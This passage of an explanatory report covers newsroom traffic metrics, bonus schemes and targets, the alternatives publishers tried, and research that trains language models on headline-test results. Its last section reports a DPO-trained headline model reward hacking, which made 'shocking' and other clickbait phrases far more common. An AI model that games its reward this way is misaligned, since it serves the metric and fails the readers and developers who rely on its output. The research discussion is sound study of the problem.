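| Vox Media ends traffic bonuses at a site it bought in 2013 | Its managers | Their experience of such bonuses | For at least a year |
| Gawker lets editors decide bonuses, 2015 | Its owner | His opinion of recent posts | The company went bankrupt in 2016 |
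| Trinity Mirror (now Reach) shelves individual targets, 2015 | Managers and the union | Talks after strike votes | Until 2022 |
| Reach demotes pageviews, 2026 | Its managers | Falling traffic and revenue | Began in 2026 |

Almost nobody has tested restricting access to metrics or ending traffic-based pay against a comparison group. The Kenyan trial had one, but it tested introducing traffic-based pay, not ending it. The other evidence is mostly interviews, managers' explanations and staff complaints.

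### What The New York Times kept from its reporters

When Petre interviewed staff at The New York Times, access to traffic data was mostly limited to editors. They had no rules about when to consult it or what to conclude from it, according to *Analytics at The New York Times*, a chapter of her 2015 Tow Center report. Reporters' annual reviews counted their stories on the printed front page but not online traffic.

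The Tow Center's *The Thinking Behind Restricted Access to Metrics* sets out the reasons staff gave Petre for the restrictions. Many feared that reporters would drop important subjects for popular ones, such as the actress Angelina Jolie, but they usually described this as a remote danger. One reporter said the newspaper's entire philosophy was opposed to it. Petre thinks editors worried more about reporters misreading the figures. Some also feared that accurate numbers would discourage reporters, who tended to assume that their story's readership roughly matched the newspaper's print circulation.

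Access to traffic figures would also have let reporters challenge an editor's judgment. When only editors had the figures, they alone decided what the figures meant, and they passed on the ones that suited them. The Tow Center's *The Invocation and Disclosure of Selective Metrics as a Management Tool* quotes an editor who would tell a reporter that 8,000 people had been reading their story at nine that morning, to persuade reporters that a place on the homepage was worth having as well as one on the front page.

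Traffic had little influence on which traditional news stories the Times assigned. Restricting access to metrics probably helped, but the paper also had great prestige, a controlling family and a review system that did not use traffic, and any of these could have had the same effect.

The newspaper's online-only teams allow a rough comparison. The Tow Center's *The Subculture of Online-only Sections* reports that staff who built interactive features had full access to traffic data, and that traffic was a major consideration in deciding which features and blogs to create, expand or cut. One reporter recalled a team working out whether an elaborate feature would draw enough readers to justify the hours it would take. This fits the idea that access to metrics changes decisions, but it could also be that staff with no chance of a front-page story need another way to justify labor-intensive work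 for the website.

Reporters got around the restriction by looking over the shoulders of web producers who had Chartbeat or by following their stories on free social media tools, according to the Tow Center's *The Black Market for Data*. A few had kept their logins from earlier jobs at the paper. The policy also denied reporters information they could have used well. One, for example, wanted to know at which paragraph readers stopped reading.

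In 2014 a Times team studying the paper's digital future cited these workarounds to argue for wider access. It told the executive editor, Dean Baquet, that reporters were getting the numbers anyway and were more likely to misread them without training. That autumn the paper set up a 23-person audience team in the newsroom. In September 2015 it opened a new in-house dashboard, Stela, to everyone in the newsroom, according to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times is trying to narrow the distance between reporters* (2016). Reporters had previously needed to ask an analyst for figures because the old system required database queries. By July 2016 Stela had 1,300 users a month, including some in marketing and product teams.

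Stela's developers tried to prevent misreading by showing how readers had found a story and not giving it a single score. New users still commonly asked, "Is this number good?" Stela's lead growth editor was pleased that the tool could help develop story ideas, since a story with many comments might deserve a follow-up. Times reporters had generally accepted metrics only for packaging stories. In *Metrics Are Everywhere in Media. Here's How They Help*, Zhang (2018), then an analytics manager at the Times, wrote that the newspaper tries to be "data informed rather than data driven". Petre's interviews ended in the year Stela opened, so they can't show whether coverage changed once reporters could see their numbers.

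American Journalism Review (2014) reported that March that The Verge, a technology site owned by Vox Media, also withheld detailed figures from its reporters. Within a year, its editor-in-chief had started sharing them for the first time since the site opened in 2011. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, didn't let editorial staff look up their own traffic whenever they liked, because they might miss why a story had done well or badly. This gave its journalists some protection from traffic figures, but the figures still influenced the company's own decisions. Digiday's *Why top digital publishers are betting on data dashboards for reporters* reported that News Corp still regarded pageviews and visits as the backbone of its business.

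### Bonuses at Gawker and Vox Media

Gawker revised its traffic bonuses several times before ending them. In 2008, a writer's chance of a bonus depended on how popular their posts had been that month, according to Digiday's *Performance Pay Arrives for Journalism*. By 2012, whole teams earned the bonus, worth up to 20% of monthly payroll. Between those years, Gawker switched from pageviews to unique visitors because its editors were inflating pageviews with picture galleries and clickbait headlines (Digiday, *Pageview Journalism Gets a Reset*).

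A team bonus should weaken each writer's incentive to chase traffic. If ten writers share a bonus equally, each gets a tenth of the bonus money earned by attracting extra readers. At Gawker, though, the site's editor decided how to divide the money, and the company still ranked writers individually, which kept much of the pressure on each writer.

In January 2015 Gawker's owner, Nick Denton, announced that a small group of senior editors, known as the Politburo, would set each site's bonus by judging its work. An office screen that had charted traffic would show the editors' favourite stories instead. Denton blamed traffic-chasing for a decline in the company's posts during 2014 and wrote that its journalists had become "slaves to the Facebook algorithm". But Gawker was also losing to BuzzFeed in the competition for viral traffic, and Columbia Journalism Review's *When metrics drive newsroom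 culture* (2015) attributes the reversal to that failure.

The Tow Center's *A Moment of Convergence on Metrics?* gives Petre's reasons for doubting that the change would last. Denton had talked before about caring less about traffic without changing how he paid people. The Big Board stayed on the wall, and the company still calculated what each writer cost per thousand visitors. Tommy Craggs, who led the Politburo, told Petre that he wasn't worried about losing traffic, partly because years of incentives had trained the writers to pursue stories that would draw it. If he was right, the writers kept the habits the bonus had taught them even after it ended.

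The company went bankrupt the following year after losing a privacy lawsuit, too soon to show whether those habits would have faded.

Vox Media acted earlier, in 2013, when it bought Curbed, a network of blogs about property and food, and asked it to drop its traffic bonuses. "People respond to incentives," Curbed's founder, Lockhart Steele, told Digiday for *Publishers sour on traffic-based bonuses*, adding that a bonus based only on traffic can distort the work. Steele, by then Vox Media's editorial director, had been managing editor of Gawker, which used traffic bonuses when it couldn't afford full salaries for all its writers. He didn't think the bonuses were wrong in principle, but he thought Gawker's mistake was to keep them for too long.

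Forbes kept paying outside contributors by traffic, and paid more for returning readers than for one-time visitors. Lewis DVorkin, its chief product officer, argued that the audience's opinion of a writer should count alongside an editor's. Forbes didn't pay its salaried staff writers this way.

Traffic-based pay has continued since these retreats. Kotaku, once a Gawker site, reported on new contracts at TheGamer, a games site owned by Valnet. Lex Luddy, a former junior editor at TheGamer, said that writers had previously received pageview bonuses on top of base pay, but the new contracts would pay nothing for an article below a minimum number of readers. Some staff called this a "soft layoff". The Kenyan contract had the same kind of threshold, and writers under it published far fewer articles.

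### The Herald Sun's bonus for subscriptions

In June 2019 the Herald Sun, a Melbourne tabloid owned by News Corp, began testing bonuses of 10 to 50 Australian dollars for reporters. MediaPost's *News Corp's 'Herald Sun' Offers Reporters Cash For Clicks* (2019) explains that a reporter earned money when enough readers who landed on their paywalled story subscribed. Higher payments also depended on how many pages those new subscribers viewed. The bonuses could add up to hundreds of dollars a week.

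*Cash for clicks* (Gettler, 2019) reports that the company's revenue from almost 150 Australian titles had fallen by 7%. Digital subscriptions had risen from 409,000 to 493,200 in a year, but not enough to make up for lost print sales and advertising. By rewarding subscriptions, the company was trying to pay reporters directly for what kept the paper open.

Gettler expected the bonuses to encourage clickbait and to favour sex, crime and entertainment over politics. That may be too pessimistic, because the stories people will pay to read aren't always the ones that get the most clicks. But neither Gettler, writing a month after the trial became public, nor the trial's supporters had any results to go on.

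Union members at News Corp Australia also opposed a plan to set subscription targets, refusing to accept individual targets that managers could use to discipline them, according to AdNews' *News Corp's plans to set subscription targets for journalists*. Missing a target can put a reporter's salary at risk, whereas missing a bonus does not.

### Trinity Mirror's retreat

In June 2015 Trinity Mirror, which published many of Britain's regional newspapers, announced individual audience targets for its journalists in Birmingham and Coventry, along with plans to cut 25 editorial jobs. *Trinity Mirror Midlands journalists rebel over plan* (Turvill, 2015) reports that the National Union of Journalists' branches in both cities passed motions of no confidence. Members in Coventry predicted that the targets would reward fluffy stories and lists at the expense of investigations that take time to develop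 and check. The company said it had no plans to link the targets to pay. A union organiser replied that a target is meaningless without some sanction for missing it.

The company tried the targets at the Manchester Evening News and planned to extend them in January 2016. Neil Benson, its regional editorial director, denied that they would encourage clickbait. He said managers would look at engagement as well as pageviews because the company wanted loyal local readers. Turvill and Ponsford's *Five NUJ chapels vote for strike action over Trinity Mirror audience targets* reports both his defence and the union's objection that individual targets would discourage journalists from working together.

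Chapels in Liverpool, Birmingham, Newcastle, Coventry and Llandudno voted to strike, and that December the company gave way. HoldtheFrontPage's *Trinity Mirror shelves plans for individual web targets* quotes Benson's email telling staff that the company would not set individual goals "at this stage". Team targets stayed, and each writer would meet a manager monthly to discuss building a personal audience. Writers could still volunteer for an individual goal.

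This is the clearest case of staff opposition changing a policy, since the company backed down within weeks of the ballots. But the union won less than the headlines suggested, because managers still discussed each writer's audience every month and the wording of the email left the company free to try again.

### Reach's benchmarks

The company, by then called Reach, did so in March 2022. The new scheme, Accelerated Personal Development, gave most regional news reporters a monthly benchmark of between 80,000 and 850,000 pageviews, depending on their publication and role, according to HoldtheFrontPage, a news site for the regional press. Reach based the benchmarks on average traffic per role in the previous autumn. If a few very popular stories raised that average, as they usually do, more than half of its reporters could have started below their "minimum".

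General reporters at the biggest titles had a benchmark of 850,000. According to the documents, reporters with less than half of that were asked to raise their traffic by 40% by July and 70% by December, and those between half and the full figure by 20% and 35%. Taken literally, the rules gave a reporter just below half the benchmark a higher December target than one just above it.

| Monthly pageviews at the start | Needed by July | Needed by December |
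|---|---|---|
| 420,000 | 588,000 | 714,000 |
| 430,000 | 516,000 | 580,500 |
| 800,000 | 960,000 | 1,080,000 |
| 850,000 | No increase stated | No increase stated |

The reporter with 420,000 pageviews has to overtake the one with 430,000 by a wide margin. The reporter with 800,000 has to end the year 27% above a benchmark that a slightly more popular colleague has already met. Reach said the pilot was flexible and "not designed to be punitive", so editors may never have applied the rules this strictly.

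Other details had more effect on the kind of journalism the scheme encouraged. Public interest specialists at the biggest titles had a benchmark of 560,000, a third lower than general reporters, to allow for their stories drawing fewer readers. The benchmark for court reporters there was only slightly lower than for general reporters, at 800,000. When two reporters shared a byline, each received half the pageviews, so working together made it harder for both to reach their benchmark. The union had warned about this effect on cooperation in 2015.

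According to HoldtheFrontPage's *Union shares fears for reporters' wellbeing over page view targets*, the union asked Reach to pause the scheme, and Reach agreed to talk but refused to pause it.

David Higgerson, then Reach's chief audience officer, made the managers' case to Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that June. According to the transcript, *Sustainability of local journalism* (2022), he described the benchmarks as a basis for "honest conversations" about what the company needed from each job to keep paying for it. He said that journalists wanted to know how their work helped sustain the newsroom, and that local reporting can't serve its civic purpose if few people read it. He rejected the idea that targets would push reporters towards shocking stories, arguing that a local site that took that approach would lose its readers within a year.

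Much of this is reasonable. Reach employed about 1,500 local journalists and depended on advertising, and reporters can't respond to low readership if they don't know about it. But the company's evidence was weak. When an MP asked whether it had analysed how the targets affected accuracy, Higgerson said it had done no specific analysis, but that editors would report any decline in accuracy or rise in complaints. Journalists in Wales had complained to MPs that stories that were trivial or unconnected to Wales were appearing more often because they drew pageviews. Higgerson denied this and pointed to the Welsh site's awards. Neither side gave the committee a count of such stories.

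Reach paid no bonuses for meeting the benchmarks. Higgerson told the committee that the unions had long opposed bonuses, partly because they could tempt a reporter to choose the wrong stories. Newsquest, a rival publisher, had introduced bonuses in 2020. According to HoldtheFrontPage, a reporter on one of its daily papers earned an extra 5% of salary for averaging 500,000 pageviews a month, and 10% for averaging a million. Newsquest's editorial director called the scheme "very successful" and mocked Reach for offering its reporters nothing.

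The company's evidence of success was that about 200 journalists received a bonus each quarter, out of an average workforce of 626. This figure reflects traffic, not the quality of the articles. The union responded with a survey of its members at Newsquest, in which 72% thought their targets were unachievable and 80% said the pressure caused them stress. *Rival accuses Newsquest and Reach of treating journalists like 'battery hens'* (Kersley, 2022) notes that the union didn't disclose how many people had answered. Members who disliked the scheme had more reason to respond, so the percentages probably overstate the discontent. The "battery hens" remark came from an unnamed insider at a third publisher, National World, which set targets for whole titles instead of individuals.

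### When the traffic stopped paying

Reach stopped pursuing a high volume of articles when doing so no longer brought in money. In the first half of 2026, its referrals from Google fell by 55%, its website audience by 40% and its total revenue by 9%, to £232.9 million. *Reach moves away from 'volume' as traffic, revenue and share price plunge* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Piers North, as saying that the company had produced so many articles to attract those referrals. Reach now plans to concentrate on original journalism, subscriptions and video. Its share price fell by nearly a quarter after the announcement.

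In September, Reach told staff that it would cut about 220 editorial jobs, create 60 and close three local websites. By the end of the year, it would replace pageviews as its main measure with the time readers actively spend on its sites (Tobitt, 2026, *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs*).

A few days earlier Higgerson, by then chief content officer, had told a conference that investigations had become "harder and harder to justify" under the pageview model. Subscriptions had made room for more of them, he said, and Reach was sending more reporters to magistrates' courts because readers wanted the coverage. *Reach online subs have 'opened door' to more court and investigative reporting* (Tobitt, 2026) reports the speech. In 2022 Higgerson had told MPs that the company was not compromising its journalism for profit. He was now promoting a new strategy and had a reason to criticise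 the old one. Even so, a senior manager had conceded much of what union members in Coventry predicted eleven years earlier.

The union's objections had not changed in the meantime, but Reach had more to lose by ignoring them, because Google no longer reliably sent readers to the stories that had competed with slow investigations. In 2015 the staff had forced a retreat while the traffic strategy still looked profitable, and they kept their jobs on much the same terms. The larger change in 2026 came with a net loss of about 160 editorial jobs, which makes it harder to produce the original reporting that Reach now says it wants.

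Reach has added paywalls to its sites one at a time since November 2025, and 22 had them by September 2026. Researchers could compare the court reports and investigations at those titles with those at titles without a paywall yet, if they account for Reach having started with one of its biggest titles.

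## Replacing the traffic metric and publishing fewer stories

Reach decided to judge its journalism by active reading time instead of pageviews. This changed the target, whereas ending a bonus or hiding a dashboard only reduces the pressure to meet the existing one. Other publishers had changed their targets years earlier, and several of them also published fewer stories.

Falling search traffic made both steps more urgent in 2026. Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's decline, according to *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Chatbots have not made up the loss. They account for less than 1% of publishers' pageviews, even after ChatGPT's referrals more than tripled in a year, according to *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (Axios, 2026).

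A British trade body had expected a smaller fall. Its study of eight large publishers found that Google referrals fell 7.1% in one quarter of 2025. From this, *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) projected that referrals would halve by the third quarter of 2027. Although that extrapolates a long way from one quarter, it implies a fall of only about 25% a year.

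### Reading time and teasing headlines

Engaged time is the most common replacement for pageviews because it can show when visitors click, are disappointed and leave. Hearst UK, which publishes Good Housekeeping and Cosmopolitan, used AI to separate headlines that made the story's point clear from those that teased it. Malcolm Coles, its audience growth director, said the teasing headlines had lower engaged time (Tobitt, 2026, *Hearst starts with ‘why’ as journalists asked to produce fewer articles*).

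Whether reading time penalises clickbait depends on whether a newsroom measures the total or the average. Suppose 300 people spend two minutes each on a story they want to read, and a teasing headline attracts another 500 who leave after ten seconds. The extra visitors raise total reading time from 600 to about 683 minutes but lower the average from 120 to about 51 seconds.

| All figures invented | Clear headline | Teasing headline |
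|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 300 | 800 |
| Total reading time | 10 hours | 11.4 hours |
| Average time per click | 120 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Median time per click | 120 seconds | 10 seconds |

The teasing headline gets more clicks and slightly more total reading time, but the clear one has a higher average and median reading time per visit. Reach's new measure could therefore encourage or discourage teasing headlines, depending on whether managers look at the total or at the time per visit.

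An average is biased too, because a newsroom can raise it by putting off casual readers. For example, a headline that only tax lawyers understand will attract a few of them, who will read to the end. Readers also spend more time on longer articles and on those with busy comment sections. The Times of London found that the first five comments on an article made a big difference to the time people spent there, and the effect kept growing up to about 50 comments, according to Digiday's *How The Times of London increased digital subscribers 19% in a year*. An editor can get those comments by choosing a subject that readers will argue about.

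### The Guardian's "Deeply read" list

Chris Moran, the Guardian's head of editorial innovation, explained in Editor & Publisher's *The Guardian discovers what’s ‘deeply read’* that the paper's journalists cared about median reading time but couldn't tell what a good time was. He developed a score that compares active reading time with the article's length and awards one to five clocks, so a short piece can earn five if readers stay with it.

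In February 2024 the newspaper began showing readers a "Deeply read" list based on this score. The raw scores would have filled the list with odd or old articles that a handful of people had read closely. Nieman Lab (2024) reports that, to prevent this, the list includes only articles from the past 24 hours, uses eight hours of reader data and leaves out articles that drew very little interest.

The score and the click count favour different stories. *Unlocking Popularity*, published by SFB 1472, a research centre at the University of Siegen, reports that an academic who compared the two public lists for a week never saw more than one or two stories on both. But the stories the score favours aren't always more important. On the day the deeply read list appeared, the most-clicked story on the Guardian's American site was about a court ruling on fertility treatment in Alabama, and the most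 deeply read one compared the *Dune* films with the novel. People who click on a comparison like that are mostly fans already, so they read it closely. Moran wanted a measure that would find good pieces with small audiences, and this one does, but it doesn't measure whether the public needed to know about the ruling.

The score could also reward bad writing. Readers take longer over a confusing paragraph than a clear one of the same length, and a score based on reading time goes up whether they are confused or interested.

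### Readers who come back

For publishers that sell subscriptions, the best-supported alternative to pageviews is how often a reader visits. According to Nieman Lab, researchers at Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism analysed 13 terabytes of anonymous reader data from the Chicago Tribune, the Indianapolis Star and the San Francisco Chronicle to find habits associated with keeping or cancelling a subscription.

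Medill Local News Initiative's *Medill’s Subscriber Data Analysis* (2019) gives the results as test statistics, in which a negative number means that a habit goes with staying and anything beyond 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. Regular reading scored −10.3 at the Chronicle, −8.5 at the Star and −5.5 at the Tribune. Pageviews per day visited scored +13.5 at the Chronicle and +2.6 at the Star, so subscribers who opened more pages on the days they visited were more likely to cancel. Time per page also went with cancelling at both papers. (These numbers show how clear each association is, and say little about its size.)

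The researchers did not expect that. According to America's Newspapers' *2020 Mega-Conference*, Edward Malthouse, who led the work, suggested that intrusive advertising might explain it, since a subscriber who opens more pages sees more adverts. Or heavy readers may have subscribed to follow one big story and left when it ended. Either way, a newsroom that replaced pageviews with time per page would have adopted another measure that was associated with losing subscribers at two of the three papers.

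None of this shows that making people visit more often would make them stay. Subscribers who like a newspaper both open it every morning and keep paying for it, so sending alerts to an indifferent subscriber may raise the number of visits and change nothing else. Visits needn't involve news, either. At least half of The New York Times's subscribers pay for a bundle or for several products, such as Games and Cooking, according to *Subscriptions Are Rising at Big News Publishers*, and someone who comes only for the daily puzzle still counts as a regular visitor.

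Publishers can also improve retention by making it more awkward to leave. The Times of London lets subscribers share up to three free "bonus accounts" with friends and family. Tobitt (2026), in *Times ‘fewer, better stories’ strategy leads to run of audience growth*, describes these accounts as a barrier to cancelling. A subscriber who stays because a daughter uses one improves the retention figure as much as a subscriber who stays for the reporting.

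### Crediting a story with a subscription

Some publishers count the subscriptions each article brings in. The Daily Mail's Deep Dive, a team of 18 that makes interactive stories, gains up to 100 per article on average, according to *Mail's interactive storytelling strand Deep Dive drives up to 100 average subs* (Brooker, 2026). Subscriptions are more closely tied to the publisher's income than clicks are, and much harder to win with a misleading headline.

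It is hard to decide which article earned the money from a subscription. The simplest rule, last-touch attribution, gives all the credit to the last article a person opened before subscribing. Suppose someone reads 30 reports on the local council over three months, then hits the paywall on a restaurant review and signs up. The review gets credit for the subscription and the council reports get none. If the editor then moves the council reporter to restaurants, the newspaper loses the coverage that persuaded the reader to subscribe.

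Digiday's *Publishers are growing audiences by producing less content* reports that publishers have been moving away from this rule. Spreading the credit more fairly doesn't remove the incentive, though. Moran told Digiday that the Guardian knows its environmental coverage persuades people to donate. That coverage suits the newspaper's principles, but Moran warned that focusing too much on such figures can push the journalism in the wrong direction. The Herald Sun went further and tied reporters' bonuses to subscriptions.

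### Scores that combine several measures

A composite score should be harder to game, because a trick that raises one component often lowers another. The analytics company smartocto calculates "read depth" from attention time, text length, scrolling and average reading time (*Metrics that matter in 2025*). A teasing headline would do badly on most of these measures.

But someone has to decide how much each component counts. *Kaleida launches the Attention Index* describes an index that combined data from publishers with Facebook likes and shares on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10 shares to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 1,000. An editor who sees only the final ranking can't challenge such choices.

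The Post and Courier, in Charleston, South Carolina, used a simpler combination of metrics that staff could check for themselves. A story had to attract 500 unique visitors and hold them for at least 1.2 minutes. When one fell short, Digiday reports, staff re-evaluated it and changed the headline or keywords. The rule therefore mostly improved how stories were presented, and would have done little for a thorough report on a subject that interested 300 people.

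### Publishing less

The Guardian learned from its analytics tool that a large part of what it published had almost no readers, and it cut its weekly output by a third within a year. Several other newsrooms have reported similar experiments.

| Publisher | Cut in output | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian, 2019 | One third of weekly output | UK monthly visitors rose from 23.4 million to 25 million |
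| Le Monde, 2017 to 2019 | 25% of articles | Online audience and circulation each rose 11% |
| The Post and Courier, 2017 to 2019 | From 50–65 stories a day to 30 | Digital subscribers rose from 1,700 to 6,000 |
| The Times, 2019 | 15% of online Home News stories | Daily time in that section of the phone app rose from about 22 to 28 minutes |
| The Times, 2024 to 2026 | From over 200 stories a day to about 150 | Three record months for traffic; digital subscribers up 7% in a year |
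| Hearst UK, from 2025 | No figure given | Good Housekeeping's UK audience was up 98% on the year in July 2025 and down 1.4% in May 2026 |

The Times made its first cut in the number of stories after a three-month review. Eight freelancers and tagging software classified 1,000 articles from each section by 16 features, such as tone, format and type of headline. The audience team then compared these features with ten measures of engagement, including pageviews, time on page, comments, saves and shares. News with nothing exclusive in it did badly, so the paper published less of it. Clickbait-style headlines did not bring The Times more readers from Facebook, but headlines with quotations did.

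In 2024 the paper reviewed its output again and found that a quarter of its stories had fewer than 2,000 readers each. Many of these reported a single fact that readers could find anywhere. The news desk has since cut its output by 20% and the sports desk by 30%, without cutting staff. Anna Sbuttoni, the deputy head of digital, told Tobitt that reporters no longer "have to file every spit and cough of a story". She gave the example of a piece on the end of coal power in Britain, which the environment editor might once have filed as a quick news item. With more time and archive pictures, it became the most-read piece on the website.

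From about the first half of 2025, Hearst UK made staff fill in a spreadsheet before pitching an article, giving a proposed headline and the article's purpose. The purposes they could choose included Google search, Google Discover (a feed of suggested articles on phones), social media, newsletters and members. Many writers turned out to be aiming at search but getting their readers from Discover, which calls for different headlines. Site editors could now turn down a story meant for search if its subject had never brought in any search traffic.

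Most of these answers name a source of traffic. A journalist can complete the form without explaining what readers would learn, and managers at some brands worked to reduce the share of articles that staff had filed under "other reasons". Hearst also set a minimum of 1,000 pageviews per article, and between 20% and 70% of articles fell below it, depending on the brand or section. Coles acknowledged that this was partly because Google sets a high bar for showing health articles. So a well-researched medical article could miss the minimum because of Google's policy, and an editor following the data would publish fewer like it.

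### How much the cuts explain

All of these are publishers' own accounts, and none includes a comparison group. Part of the improvement is also arithmetic. If The Times published 200 stories a day and fewer than 2,000 people read each of the bottom 50, those 50 had at most 100,000 readings in total. Suppose the other 150 averaged 10,000 readers each, which is an invented figure. Dropping the bottom 50 would then lose at most about 6% of the paper's readings and raise the average per story by at least 25%, even if no article improved. It is therefore not surprising that the cuts lost few readers, but growth in the total needs another explanation, such as better use of the reporters' time.

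Several other changes at the Times could explain its growth. It moved to a .com address in 2024 and did a lot of technical work on search. It also stopped holding stories for fixed online editions, promoted its reporters on social media and expanded its personal finance coverage. Its search traffic in February 2026 was 29% higher than a year earlier, while publishers in general were losing search traffic, and the technical work seems at least as likely a cause as the shorter list of stories. The growth in subscriptions is less striking. Digital subscribers rose 7% to 659,000, a gain of about 43,000 in a year, which is slightly fewer than the 48,000 or so that the paper gained in the year to 2019.

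News events also distort the comparisons. The Guardian reached its 25 million visitors in December 2019, when Britain held a general election, and there had been no election the previous December. Le Monde kept hiring while it cut articles, reaching 500 journalists, so more people worked on fewer stories. A struggling newspaper that cuts both staff and output shouldn't expect the same result. *Stop adding hay to the haystack* (Stephen, 2014) describes an earlier case in which the Telegraph credited a rise in traffic both to publishing less and to paying more attention to Facebook, with no way to separate the two effects.

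In 2026, the loss of search visitors can make the metrics that replace traffic look better than they should. Suppose a site has 60,000 casual visitors who stay 30 seconds and 40,000 regulars who stay two minutes. If the casual audience shrinks by 40%, the share of regulars rises from 40% to 53%, and average reading time rises from 66 to 77 seconds. The remaining readers behave as before, but the site has lost 24,000 people. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that direct visits and visits through a site's own links grew as search declined, so some of the apparent gain in loyalty may be real. A publisher would have to follow the same readers over time to find out.

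Failures are also less likely to become public. Coles and Sbuttoni described their results at an industry conference, and a publisher that had cut a quarter of its stories and lost readers would have little reason to present there. Coles did disclose Good Housekeeping's later dip, which he attributed to staff spending more time on newsletters and Apple News. Hearst introduced its spreadsheet brand by brand, so it could compare magazines that already used it with those that did not. That comparison would be better evidence than any of the figures in the table.

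The Reuters Institute's *Making the cut* looks at seven outlets in different countries that limit their output and finds "varying degrees of success". The clearest successes never published much to begin with. Mediapart, a French investigative site, has relied on its readers' money since it opened in 2008 and publishes 12 to 15 articles a day. In 2021 it had more than 221,000 subscribers and made a profit of about 4 million on revenue of 21.3 million. Denník N, in Slovakia, takes a similar approach. When the pop star Miroslav Žbirka died, it published a brief alert and left the longer pieces for later. These outlets show that a small output can pay for itself, but not that an established newspaper will gain by shrinking.

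Denník N and The Times can also leave routine news to others because other outlets still publish it. A local newspaper often can't, and if it stops covering a planning inquiry because only 400 people read the last report, there may be no other account of what was decided.

### What a subscriber is worth

When a disappointed reader leaves, the amount of money a site loses depends on whether it relies on advertising or subscriptions. Suppose a misleading headline brings in 10,000 extra pageviews and advertisers pay £5 per thousand, so the site earns £50. Suppose it also drives away three regular readers who would each have opened 20 pages a month for another ten months. At the same advertising rate, those 600 lost pageviews would have earned £3.

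| All figures invented | Funded by advertising | £10 monthly subscription plus advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from extra pageviews | £50 | £50 |
| Later loss from three departures | £3 | £303 |
| Net result | +£47 | −£253 |

A publisher with paying subscribers has a financial reason to care whether its stories deliver what their headlines promise. But the £50 appears that afternoon, while the cancellations come over the following weeks and no dashboard links them to the headline. So although subscriptions improve the company's incentive, an editor watching live figures may never notice it.

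Some evidence suggests that readers leave for such reasons. In a Nieman Lab survey cited by the Reuters Institute, nearly 13% of respondents thought a publication had become too clickbaity, insubstantial or not worth paying for, and as many had cancelled because there was too much to read.

The model works less well for people who don't pay. The Reuters Institute warns that publishers could end up "super-serving richer and more educated audiences", deepen ideological divisions and leave reliable news behind paywalls while falsehoods stay free. Readers' willingness to pay also undercounts the value of court reporting, because a community benefits when judges and police know that a reporter may be present, whether or not its members subscribe. The Guardian avoids part of the problem by asking for contributions instead of using a paywall, though it still depends on the subjects that move people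 to give.

Subscription revenue can also grow without more subscribers. Mather Economics, a consultancy that tracks hundreds of news organisations, found that the median publisher's subscriber numbers stayed flat while its digital subscription revenue rose by about 35%, according to *Subscriptions Are Rising at Big News Publishers*. Most of that increase must have come from charging existing subscribers more. The top tenth of publishers increased their subscriber numbers by 77%.

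A publisher that adopts the model still depends on Google. Visitors from search are about three times as likely to subscribe as those from Discover, so publishers are losing potential subscribers as search traffic falls. Smaller publishers have lost the most search traffic and have the least money to build the apps, puzzles and newsletters that larger ones use to bring readers back.

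## Experiments that train language models on audience response

In the newsrooms described so far, people decided how traffic figures would affect the next story. When a publisher trains a language model on those figures, the training directly changes what the model writes. Researchers have tried this with the results of real headline tests and, more often, with audiences simulated by another language model.

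### How winning headlines become training data

The experiment closest to the newsroom evidence is *From What Works to Why It Works*, by the marketing researchers Tong Wang, K. Sudhir and Hengguang Zhou. They collected the articles behind 23,437 headlines from Upworthy's tests and trained a language model to write a headline for a given article. Unlike the Kenyan writers on pay-per-click, who could move from local news to politics, this model could only change the wording.

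The standard way to train on such data is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), which applies DPO to news text, describes two steps. Developers first train a model to imitate good examples, then adjust it on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. They can use pairs collected long ago.

DPO can do without a reward model and reinforcement learning because of a mathematical shortcut. Write π₀(h) for the probability that the starting model produces headline h, and π(h) for the probability after training. If r(h) is the score from a reward model and β is the weight of the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the best possible model is

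π(h) = π₀(h) × e^(r(h)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(h) = β × ln(π(h)/π₀(h)) + β × ln Z, so anyone who knows the two probabilities can work out the reward score, apart from a constant. The chance that a winning headline w beats a losing headline l depends only on the difference between their scores, and the constant cancels. DPO therefore trains the model directly to minimise

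loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^(−βD))], with D = ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l)).

D measures how much more training has raised the winner's probability than the loser's. Before training, D is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as winners become more likely and losers less likely.

β determines how much training amplifies a small advantage. Suppose headlines with a negative word beat those without one 54% of the time, as Gligorić and colleagues found at Upworthy, and the starting model puts a negative word in half its headlines. If nothing else affects the result, the best model at each value of β would do the following.

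| β | Headlines with a negative word after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 96% |

With β at 1, the model writes each kind of headline as often as a newsroom would publish it if it drafted one of each and always ran the winner. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the same slight advantage makes writing the favored kind close to a rule. The optimizers Hagar and Diakopoulos interviewed needed newsletters and meetings to turn test results into rules.

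### "Shocking" in 44% of headlines

The starting model used the word "shocking" in 0.7% of its headlines, and after standard fine-tuning it used the word in 43.7%. The odds of the word appearing rose by a factor of about 110. With β at 0.1, the formula above would give an increase that large from a modest reader preference, with "shocking" headlines winning about 62% of their comparisons.

The training also increased hyperbole and narrowed the vocabulary. Sudhir (2026) reports in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, slides for a marketing conference, that standard DPO made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times more common. The model overused its five most frequent words, and words outside the 500 most common almost disappeared.

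Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, and the description fits. Upworthy's tests compared headlines on a site whose writers used many styles. No test measured how readers respond when nearly half of all headlines contain the same word, such as "shocking", so the model's headlines went far beyond the evidence it was trained on. A newsroom would probably notice the repetition within a morning.

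Some of the training data may also be noise. Sudhir illustrated the data with the Upworthy test discussed earlier and attributed its result, 26 clicks against 19, to framing, but a lead that small could easily be luck. Such noise should mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a rare word appears in few pairs, so a few lucky wins can make it look effective.

### Training a model on reasons

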